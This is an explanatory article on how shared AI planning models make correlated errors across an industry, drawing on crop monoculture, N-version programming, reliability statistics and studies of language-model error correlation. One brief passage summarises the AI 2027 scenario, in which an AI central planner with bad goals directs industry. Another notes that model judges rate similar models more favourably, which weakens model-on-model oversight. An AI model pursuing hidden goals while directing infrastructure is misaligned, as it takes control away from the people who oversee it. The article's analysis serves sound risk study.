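# Shared AI planners and correlated errors across an industry

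## What a shared planner is and why its errors matter

A shared planner is one AI model or forecasting program that many firms, or all the stages of an industry, rely on when deciding what to build, buy, design or schedule. Firms have always made planning mistakes, but firms that share a planner tend to make the same mistake at the same time. When one firm is wrong, its customers can no longer count on finding another that judged better.

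Suppose a country's steelmakers, chip plants, electric utilities and builders all use one model's forecast of demand five years ahead to decide how much to expand, and the forecast is a sixth too low. When the orders arrive, a builder who runs short of steel cannot buy it from another mill, because that mill expanded based on the same forecast. A steelmaker who wants to expand quickly finds that the utility has no spare power and the builders have no spare crews.

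In an invented example for steel alone, four steelmakers each plan to supply a quarter of the market. True demand will be 120 million tonnes, but their shared forecast is 100, so each firm builds for 25 and the country ends up 20 million tonnes short. If the firms instead use their own forecasts of 90, 100, 140 and 142 million tonnes, each forecast is at least as far off as the shared one. Yet a quarter of each adds up to 118, so the shortage is only 2. The two firms that built too much will regret it, and the shortage shrinks this much only because the errors fall on both sides of true demand. If all four firms had forecast too little demand, separate forecasts would have helped much less.

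### What a planning model does

A planning model is any AI model or forecasting program whose output decides what a firm builds, buys, designs or schedules. It usually starts by forecasting demand, then uses the forecast to set capacity, such as the number of furnaces or megawatts. It may then compare sites and suppliers, design parts, and set the order in which crews and materials arrive. Each task can go wrong across many firms in a different way. A bad demand forecast leaves every firm with too little or too much capacity. A bad design puts the same weak part in every factory. A schedule that looks sensible for one firm can lead fifty firms to seek the same cranes in the same month.

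Such models are older than machine learning. In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis, which records what each industry buys from every other. A planner can use these records to calculate how much steel and electricity a target for finished goods requires. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) recounts that in 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His forecast came within a couple of percentage points, accurate enough to be worth sharing.

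Leontief's tables also show why one industry's error becomes another's problem. Production runs in stages, such as mining, steel, chips or assembly, and each stage needs the output of others. Slack and redundancy keep a mistake at one stage from stopping the rest. Slack is spare capacity, stock or time that absorbs an error before it halts production. For example, a builder with a yard full of steel beams can keep working for some weeks if deliveries stop. Redundancy means having several producers or units at a stage, any of which can cover for another. A shared planner can weaken both. If one forecast sets the size of both the plants and the reserves, the reserves will be too small in the same year that firms need them, and producers who built to the same wrong figure cannot cover for each other.

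### Three arrangements

Firms can come to depend on a common planner in different ways, and the risks differ enough to keep the cases apart.

In the loosest arrangement, many firms each consult a copy of one model. Each firm asks its own questions, supplies its own data and remains free to ignore the answer. Hiring has already moved some way towards this arrangement. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) cites a figure of 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, that rely on a single vendor, HireVue, for hiring tools. But each copy makes its recommendations without information about what the others have recommended. If the model ranks a certain river site first for an aluminium smelter, it may well do so for every smelting firm that asks, and ten firms then bid for the same land and the same grid connection.

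One model may instead issue a single plan for all firms, much as a planning ministry would. The plan can prevent crowding at the river by assigning each firm a different site, but it also removes the last decision that firms made independently. A firm that consults a copy of the model can compare the forecast with its own order book and hold back. Under a single plan, if the figure for copper ore is wrong, the mines, wire mills and transformer plants are all instructed to act on it.

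Sharing is hardest to notice when firms use different models built from the same data or the same base model, a large general model that vendors adapt to particular tasks. A survey of the firms' suppliers would show plenty of variety. Bommasani and his co-authors tested whether such variety is real, using systems that classify people and images. They compared how often every system failed the same person with how often that would happen if the failures were unrelated. Sharing training data reliably raised the rate of common failure. Sharing a base model gave mixed results, which surprised them, and much depended on how developers adapted it. Training only a small final layer on top of an unchanged base model led to more uniform outcomes than retraining the whole model. None of these systems planned a factory, so the size of the effect does not carry over, but a common origin can evidently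 matter a lot or rather little, and buyers cannot tell which from a vendor's label.

### From a corn disease to machine learning

The usual word for such uniformity, monoculture, comes from farming, and the standard example is the southern corn leaf blight of 1970. To make hybrid seed, a company has to stop one parent line from pollinating itself, which workers once did by pulling the tassels off the plants by hand. From the early 1960s, seed companies avoided this work by breeding in a trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm. By 1970 an estimated 85 to 90 percent of US corn carried the trait (Bauer, *The Corn Blight Problem*). When breeders adopted it, nobody knew that it also made corn susceptible to a new race of a fungus that had previously been a minor nuisance. The new race spread from Florida in late February to Minnesota and Ontario by the end of August.

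The harvest fell about 700 million bushels, or roughly 15 percent, below a forecast of 4.8 billion, though this figure, from Bauer, includes losses from drought. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) also puts the loss at 15 percent of the crop, worth $1 billion at the time. Shike's magazine article *When the Corn Died* gives 25 percent, which is inconsistent with the research literature.

Although nearly nine-tenths of the crop was vulnerable, only about a seventh was lost. As Bauer explains, an epidemic needs a susceptible plant, a virulent fungus and warm, damp weather all at once, and dry weather held the disease back in the western Corn Belt. Similarly, the share of an industry that relies on one model is an upper limit on exposure, but the damage depends on whether conditions ever arise in which the model is badly wrong.

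American farmers in 1970 planted more than one variety of corn, but the varieties shared a component, as do AI models built on a common base. The plant pathologist Art Hooker, whom Shike quotes, pointed out that spring that the hybrids came from many different inbred lines, yet "the cytoplasm of the American corn crop is essentially uniform." The hybrids were diverse, but not in the part of the plant that made them vulnerable. Hooker had noticed symptoms the previous autumn, when the seed for 1970 was already in storage.

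Textbooks often treat the blight as a blunder by breeders who ignored the dangers of uniformity. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* presents it as very bad luck that followed from a useful advance in seed production, and stresses that the epidemic lasted a single year. Both readings can be right. Nearly everyone adopted the advance because it was useful. The recovery was quick partly because the weather in 1971 was favorable, and partly because the industry still had an alternative. It had enough resistant or partly resistant seed for about half a crop, and it could go back to pulling tassels.

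Computer security researchers borrowed the farming analogy in the early 2000s. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that the dominance of Microsoft Windows exposed most of the world's computers to the same attacks at the same time. By one estimate, Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Worms such as Slammer and Nimda spread fast because the next machine was likely to run the same software. A trade association that had campaigned against software monopolies published the report, which is polemical in places, but its account of redundancy is sound. Duplicate machines protect well against random faults, since two machines seldom break down by chance on the same day, but they do little against a flaw that all of them share. The remedy for a shared flaw is to run more than one kind of system. Unlike a worm, a planning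 error can spread harm without an attacker, because the firms themselves carry out the faulty plan.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) used the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They proved that even a more accurate algorithm can lower the quality of a group's decisions when everyone adopts it. Bommasani and his co-authors extended the term to algorithms built from the same components. This wider sense is more useful for planning models.

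Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against condemning algorithmic monoculture because of a quick comparison with crops, and conclude that it is less of a problem than its opponents suppose. They write mainly about hiring, where a common fear is that one algorithm will shut the same people out of every job. They reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without work whether firms use one algorithm or many. That reply doesn't apply to industrial planning, where the total isn't fixed, so if every steelmaker builds too little, there is less steel. They find another objection stronger, that a single algorithm discards information that several separate estimates would have contained, and this objection applies directly to forecasts.

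### An AI-directed buildout

A buildout is a rapid expansion of productive capacity, from materials and power through components to finished plants. Several writers expect advanced AI to bring about one far faster than any in history. Binder gives the most explicit estimate. He assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do and can therefore operate robots, so an economy can manufacture its own workers. He uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which cover 402 industries, to calculate the fastest such an economy could grow by reinvesting what it makes. In his model, output doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. Growth would be slower at the start because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years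 the second.

Binder's model of the transition includes a planner who divides each industry's output between consumption and new capacity. Binder uses this planner as a calculating device and does not predict that one AI will direct industry. But in one of the two endings of AI 2027, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028 "where AI acts as central planner." The American system, Agent-5, uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct human workers in every detail of factory construction, and most of the new capacity goes into building still more capacity. By the end of that year the zones produce a million robots a month. Each country has its own planner at this point, but in 2029 the two governments agree to replace both with a single successor. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation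 Forethought, describes a similar path in which AI first directs human labour and robot factories later build more robot factories.

In AI 2027, the disaster comes from the AI's goals. A planner without bad intentions can still make a forecasting mistake, and fast growth would make that mistake more damaging. AI 2027 notes that the modern economy doubles about every twenty years. At that pace, leaving aside the replacement of worn-out plant, the capacity built in a year makes up a little over 3 percent of the total at the year's end. If capacity doubles every year, the share is half, so a wrong assumption that goes unnoticed for twelve months would have shaped half of the industry's capacity.

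### Planning AI in industry in 2026

No industry is run by one shared model yet. Many companies have partly adopted AI, though the evidence comes mostly from surveys by firms that sell software or advice. Deloitte's *AI in Manufacturing*, a survey of more than 140 manufacturers, found that 84 percent already get measurable value from AI but that only 20 percent of their applications have gone beyond limited use. In another 2026 survey, reported by Food Logistics, 48 percent of manufacturers had adopted predictive AI, and the share investing in AI for supply chain planning had risen 19 points to 35 percent.

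People still make most of the final decisions. In a survey by the planning-software company RELEX, reported in *AI Moves from Experimentation to Operational Decision Making* (Supply & Demand Chain Executive), 54 percent of respondents preferred that AI recommend and humans decide, and only 10 percent said they would trust it to make supply chain decisions entirely on its own. *Supply chain AI readiness lags behind widespread ambitions* (Singsit, 2026) also reports that plans for autonomous AI far exceed readiness, with trust a major obstacle. *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* (Gieger and Metzger, 2026) describes most supply chains as a patchwork of disconnected systems, with people passing decisions from one to the next. Metzger works for the software company SAP. Companies in that business have good reason to exaggerate adoption, so their admissions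 of how little runs by itself are probably the more reliable part of their accounts.

Adoption rates, however, do not measure how many firms use the same model, and a person who approves a recommendation may be approving the same one a competitor received. Products that let firms share a planner are already on sale. *From prediction to action* (Seth, 2026) describes how Amazon opened its logistics network and its AI forecasting to other businesses in 2026. Companies with no other connection to each other can now place their stock according to Amazon's forecasts of what customers will want, where and when.

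## What it means for errors to be correlated

Two firms that buy the same forecast make the same mistake, and they may make nearly the same one even if they buy different forecasts. To measure this similarity, statisticians split each forecaster's errors into a part that repeats and a part that varies, then calculate how closely the varying parts of different forecasters move together.

### Bias, variance and correlation

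The error of a forecast is the forecast minus what actually happened, so a forecast that was too low has a negative error. A forecaster's bias is the average error over many forecasts. The variance, σ², measures how widely the errors scatter around the bias, and is the average of their squared distances from it. The standard deviation, σ, is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the forecast.

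The correlation between two forecasters' errors, written ρ (rho), runs from −1 to 1. It is the average product of the two forecasters' deviations from their own biases on each occasion, divided by the product of their standard deviations. At 1, the two always miss in the same direction and in fixed proportion. At 0, one forecaster's miss doesn't help predict whether the other was high or low. Below 0, one tends to be high when the other is low, which is ideal for anyone who averages their forecasts.

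Because ρ is calculated from deviations from each forecaster's own average, it does not measure a bias that they share. Suppose ten forecasters each have a bias of −10 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent, and their errors are uncorrelated. The average of their forecasts still has a bias of −10 percent, and its typical error (the root of the mean squared error) is 11.8 percent. With a thousand such forecasters, the typical error is still just over 10 percent, because averaging removes nearly all the scatter but does not reduce the bias.

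A firm can adjust for a bias it knows about. But to know about it, the firm needs a record of the model's past errors under similar conditions, and no such record would exist for a model planning an unusually fast buildout. In a one-off decision, an unknown shared bias does the same damage as a perfectly correlated error.

### What ten forecasts are worth

The average of firms' forecasts matters to an industry even if nobody calculates it. When each firm builds for an equal share of the market it forecasts, as in the earlier example of the four steelmakers, their combined capacity equals the average of their forecasts. The error in that average is therefore the industry's shortage or surplus.

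Suppose that n forecasters have no bias, that each has variance σ², and that the errors of every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². So

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

When ρ is positive, each error behaves like the sum of a part shared by all the forecasters, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging n forecasts divides the variance of the private part by n but does not reduce the variance of the shared part.

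The effective number of forecasts is the number of independent ones whose average would be equally accurate. The average of m independent forecasts has variance σ²/m. Setting this equal to the expression above and solving for m gives

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If the errors of ten forecasts each have a standard deviation of 20 percent and are independent, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 6.3 percent. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.6, that figure rises to 16 percent, and the average is about as accurate as that of 1.6 independent forecasts. Adding more forecasters hardly helps, because the effective number of independent forecasts cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

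| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the average of ten | Effective number of ten forecasts | Effective number with unlimited forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 10 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 12.2% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 16.0% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 19.1% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 20.0% | 1 | 1 |

A correlation of only 0.1, which few buyers would notice, nearly halves the value of ten forecasts. Correlation has an even greater effect on large errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, ten steelmakers with independent errors will together fall more than 25 percent short of demand about once in 26,000 tries, compared with about once in 17 at a correlation of 0.6.

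Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed the problem more generally and found that the ceilings were very low. The value of each additional source can fall quickly when sources depend on each other. The simple formula still works if correlations differ between pairs, with ρ as the average across all pairs. But it assumes that all the forecasters are equally accurate and carry equal weight, and forecasts of unequal accuracy need different weights.

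### Agreement and correlated error

Good models agree mostly because both are right, so how often two models agree is a poor measure of how dependent they are. Two forecasts of steel demand will rise and fall together if both track demand, even if their errors are unrelated. To find the correlation between their errors, one has to subtract actual demand from each forecast, which means waiting five years if the forecasts are for five years ahead.

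The same problem arises with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a site can get a grid connection by a certain date. Suppose two models each answer 95 percent of such questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25 percent of questions (5 percent of 5 percent), and they agree on 90.5 percent. If both are instead wrong on 2 percent, joint errors are eight times as common, but agreement rises only to 94 percent, so someone who looked at agreement alone would hardly notice the change.

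A better test is to count how often both models are wrong and compare that with the product of their separate error rates, as Bommasani and his co-authors did. When questions have several possible answers, it is also useful to count how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. With three equally likely wrong answers, they would match a third of the time by chance. For capacity planning, the equivalent check is whether the models both overestimate or both underestimate demand.

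### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In the 1980s, during an argument over N-version programming, software engineers learned to compare how often programs fail together with how often they would by chance. In this method, several teams write separate programs from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the system adopts the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, even mediocre ones can form a very reliable system. Airbus had already used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner.

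In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson statistically tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version first had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already passed several million.

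The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have produced about 127 such cases. Three or more programs failed together on 704 cases, where independent failures would have produced fewer than one, and eight failed together on two cases.

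Writing the programs in different places did little to prevent shared failures. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 times, and a particular California program failed too each time. Some of the mistakes were easy to make. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

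The method's advocates objected strongly. Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students. They argued that the programs were small classroom exercises, that the testing was inadequate, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

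In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that had published failure rates. The 64-page UCLA specification fixed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. Knight and Leveson's best argument is that counting identical faults does not test whether programs fail independently, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Programs that share a fault may also rarely fail together. In their data, four programs contained the same mistaken shortcut for comparing angles, but it made more than one of them fail on the same case only eight times.

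They cited a NASA study of 20 programs that also rejected the hypothesis of independence. They conceded that all these experiments had used students. Nobody had shown that professionals would do better or worse. However, one of their participants with more than ten years of professional experience had made errors that coincided with those of a student who had none.

Separate versions can still help when their errors are correlated. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, stress that people often cite Knight and Leveson's experiment as a reason to avoid diversity, although it also showed large benefits. In the figures Knight and Leveson give in their reply, a single program failed on average about 700 times in a million cases, while a majority vote among three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed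 about once, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated its failure rate by a factor of about 40. Some groups of three, however, were less reliable than some single programs.

For a long time, the method was too expensive to use much outside safety-critical systems. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with it again because language models have made programs cheap to write. But if one language model writes all the versions, they have far more in common than the 27 students' programs did.

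### Why independent work fails together

The students did not copy each other, so the coincidences need another explanation. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, supplied one that applies well beyond software. Some inputs are harder than others. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the programmers who might have taken on the job whose programs would fail on it. Two programmers chosen at random and working separately will both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

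probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second term is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is almost never true in practice. When one program fails, the input is more likely to be hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. In nine years out of ten, conditions are ordinary and 2 percent of forecasters make a serious error. In the tenth, something unusual happens and half of them do. Within either kind of year, their errors are independent. Over all years, a forecaster makes a serious error 6.8 percent of the time. If errors were independent across all years, two given forecasters would both make one in the same year about 0.5 percent of the time, but in this example they do so 2.5 percent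 of the time. When one forecaster makes a serious error, the chance that another does too is 37 percent.

Eckhardt and Lee considered a case where the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 and no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail. A majority vote would need five programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but it needs seventeen with these coincident errors. If more than half of programs would fail on some input, adding programs to the vote makes failure on that input more likely. Similarly, when most forecasters misread an unusual year, polling more of them makes the wrong answer look better supported.

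The model assumes that everyone draws on the same range of methods. Littlewood and colleagues describe an extension by Littlewood and Miller in which the teams must use different methods, so an input that is hard for one team may be easy for another. The variance in the formula is then replaced by the covariance between the difficulties the two teams face. This covariance can be negative, which means the teams fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, but a positive one is still an improvement if it is smaller than the variance it replaces.

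### Where correlation comes from

Reliability engineers distinguish the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, which is whatever several units share that exposes them all to that cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, list examples such as the same design, software, staff, procedures and location. Firms that plan with AI have their own coupling factors, and a remedy for one may not address another.

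The most obvious source of correlated errors is a shared model. If two firms run copies of one planning model on similar data, the correlation between their errors, ρ, will be close to 1, and only differences in their own records will lower it. Switching one firm to another vendor lowers ρ if the second model is different, but models from separate vendors may have learned from the same training data. If they all learned from decades in which electricity demand grew slowly, they may all underestimate a boom in demand.

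Even unrelated models can make errors at the same time if they receive the same inputs. If an official figure overstates copper stocks, it will cause errors in both a spreadsheet and a neural network that use it. The remedy in this case is a second source of data, since adding another model that uses the same figure would not help.

Incentives can bias separate forecasters in the same direction. If customers complain more about empty shelves than about full warehouses, every vendor has reason to forecast a little high. This shared bias does not show up in ρ. An analyst may also find it safer to be wrong with everyone else than alone.

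Finally, some problems are hard for everyone, as Eckhardt and Lee showed, and this correlates errors even when firms share no model, data or incentives. Testing may increase the correlation. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. If vendors tune their planning models against the same benchmark, the models could converge in the same way, with their remaining errors concentrated in whatever the benchmark leaves out.

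### The beta factor

Industries with safety systems need to quantify common-cause failures even when they cannot trace each cause. In a common-cause failure, several units fail from one shared cause, which defeats the redundancy among them. In a cascade, one unit's failure brings down the next. For example, it would be a common-cause failure if one bad forecast left every copper mine too small, and a cascade would follow if the copper shortage then stopped the transformer plants.

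The most widely used model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, divides a unit's failures into two kinds. A fraction β comes from causes that strike all the units at once, and the remaining 1 − β strikes each unit separately. Suppose that two transformer plants each have a 1 percent chance of stopping in a given year and that either could cover for the other. If their failures are independent, both stop with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If β is 10 percent, the probability is

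(0.9 × 0.01)² + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00108,

or about 1 in 925. A third plant improves this only to about 1 in 1,000, because the shared cause stops all three. Cutting β to 1 percent, with no third plant, improves it to about 1 in 5,000. For rare failures like these, β is nearly the same number as the correlation between two plants' failures.

Engineers usually set β by judgment or from a checklist. The international safety standard IEC 61508 uses 37 questions on topics such as physical separation, diversity and training. The answers give a β between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and for devices such as valves, and between 0.5 and 5 percent for the controllers that connect them. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem arbitrary. Values for valves also can't be used to estimate β for planning software.

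The model also assumes that a shared cause disables every unit. This assumption fits a design flaw that one planner has put in every plant, but it is too pessimistic for separately built AI models, which may fail in smaller groups, as most of the 27 programs did.

A firm has to estimate any of these measures from past failures, and the failures that matter most are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence for programs that must almost never fail. Similarly, in the invented example above, a firm that gathered data only in ordinary years would find no correlation between the forecasters' errors.

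## How similar the errors of AI models are

The best way to find out whether planning models fail together would be to compare years of their forecasts for steel, copper or electricity with what happened. Researchers have mostly used tasks that are easier to mark, such as exam questions, job applications and forecasting questions with known outcomes. They have tested large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, much more than specialised planning software.

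### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models using two public leaderboards, which score many models on the same multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. On Stanford's leaderboard, Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each, and they matched on 60 percent of their joint errors, compared with a third by chance. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, 349 models matched on 42 percent of their joint errors, compared with about 13 percent by chance, and every pair of models matched more often than expected by chance.

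A common origin explained some of this agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the agreement on errors, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2 points. Accuracy mattered more there. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors about 13 points more often than two average ones. The most extreme case was a pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8 percent of the time, so a firm that bought both for variety would in effect have had one model. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

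Kim and colleagues counted only joint errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, kept all the answers and corrected for accuracy instead. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), starts from two imaginary models that have the same accuracies as the real ones but err independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. The agreement between these imaginary models is the chance agreement, and

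CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A CAPA score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. Suppose two models give the same answer to 85 percent of a set of four-option questions. If each is right 70 percent of the time, chance agreement is 52 percent (0.7 × 0.7, plus a third of 0.3 × 0.3), and CAPA is 0.69. If each is right 90 percent of the time, chance agreement is 81 percent, and CAPA is 0.20. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that slightly favor different options still count as similar.

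Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were, on both sets of questions. When nine models marked other models' answers without an answer key, they gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right on 71 percent of questions and a Llama model right on 67 percent, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, by 51 percent to 41. This is a problem for a firm that wants a second model to check the first one's plan. If both models plan for transformers to arrive within a year, the second is unlikely to flag the first one's schedule.

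### Hard questions or shared habits

Models might also fail together simply because some questions are hard, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for separately written programs. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) re-analysed the two leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. Nikhil Garg had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

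Correcting for difficulty has a weakness, because the only evidence of a question's difficulty is how many models get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and the correction removes the shared errors it should help to measure. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models' errors seemed unrelated. The similarity among OpenAI's models became visible as they added models from other companies. The researchers also proved that a flexible enough adjustment for hidden factors such as difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. Any figure for excess similarity therefore depends on the definition of independence and the choice of models.

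Models may make the same error because they share a habit or because the question is hard for all of them. The cause doesn't change the size of a steel shortage, but it matters for the remedy. Another vendor's model may avoid a shared habit, but it will probably also do poorly on a question that is hard for every model.

Difficulty does not seem to fully explain why recent leading models make similar errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 cases with a known right choice. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Five small open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, were right 66 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation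 of 0.20. Using the small models' answers to adjust for difficulty hardly changed the correlation among the leading models, and lowered it only slightly on a second set of cases. Choosing leading models from different companies also brought little independence, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models from Google.

Models with strongly correlated errors can still be the better choice if they make few errors. The accuracies and correlations imply that two of the leading models would both be wrong in about 5 percent of cases, compared with about 16 percent for two of the small ones. Adding the five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the panel's effective number of independent models, from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

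Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems (5.2 percent), compared with about 2.3 percent predicted from the correlations between pairs. In further tests, all the models tested failed on the same 7.9 percent of coding tasks and the same 12.7 percent of graduate-level science questions. Voting or otherwise choosing among the models' answers cannot help in such cases. The mathematics figure may be too high, since a faulty answer key or automatic grader can make every model appear wrong. Chen had to regrade the answers after an earlier grader misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

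### Estimates and forecasts

Industrial planners mostly need quantities, and a wrong quantity is either too high or too low, unlike a wrong multiple-choice answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested fifteen open-weight models on 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to know exactly. The models gave about 2.5 million answers. Measured in powers of ten, the errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.91 if they came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different models. At these correlations, thirty answers from one model give about as much information as 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models give about as much as 1.65.

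Averaging thirty answers from one model typically reduced the error by only 1.7 percent. If the errors had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent. Averaging removed the random variation around each model's usual answer to a question, but most of the error was in the usual answer itself. All fifteen models also tended to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate larger ones. If planning models share this tendency, they will all underestimate the largest requirements of a buildout. However, this tendency explained only about a sixth of the error that a model repeats across its answers to a question. The models were also weak by current standards, wrong by a factor of more than a hundred on 30 to 63 percent of questions.

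*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research that Spiro cites. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, but the correlation was 0.78 when Spiro left out the questions where this seemed most likely.

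Part of that 0.77 would appear even between perfect forecasters. If two of them rightly give an event a 70 percent chance and it does not happen, both have an unavoidable error of 70 points. Similarly, a war or a financial crisis can make every model's demand forecast wrong in the same direction, and using more varied models would not prevent it.

Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the Metaculus crowd later moved towards the models' predictions, but its general movement towards the truth could explain this. The test was inconclusive because it had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's errors already varied by topic in much the same way as the models' errors. That suggests the models learned some human biases from their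 training data, though the comparison covers only five topics.

Newer models cluster in a similar way. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made similar predictions, while Grok 4 and a model the researchers had trained for forecasting differed more from the others. The best mix of five forecasts took two from the specially trained model and one each from Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100, although it ranked third on its own. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because other models could replace them. The researchers gave every model the same background material, which probably made the predictions more alike than they would be among firms that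 do their own research.

Other kinds of forecasting models also share errors. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), a study of infectious disease forecasts, a combined forecast improved on a simple baseline by 34 percent, but would have improved on it by 97 percent if the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated. In one cluster of 14 models, the errors had an average correlation of 0.86.

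The correlations for language models translate into effective numbers as follows.

| Task | Models | Correlation of errors | Effective number of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough estimates (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | Answers from one open-weight model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Rough estimates (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | Different open-weight models | 0.59 | 1.4 |
| Yes-or-no forecasts (Spiro) | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 1.2 |
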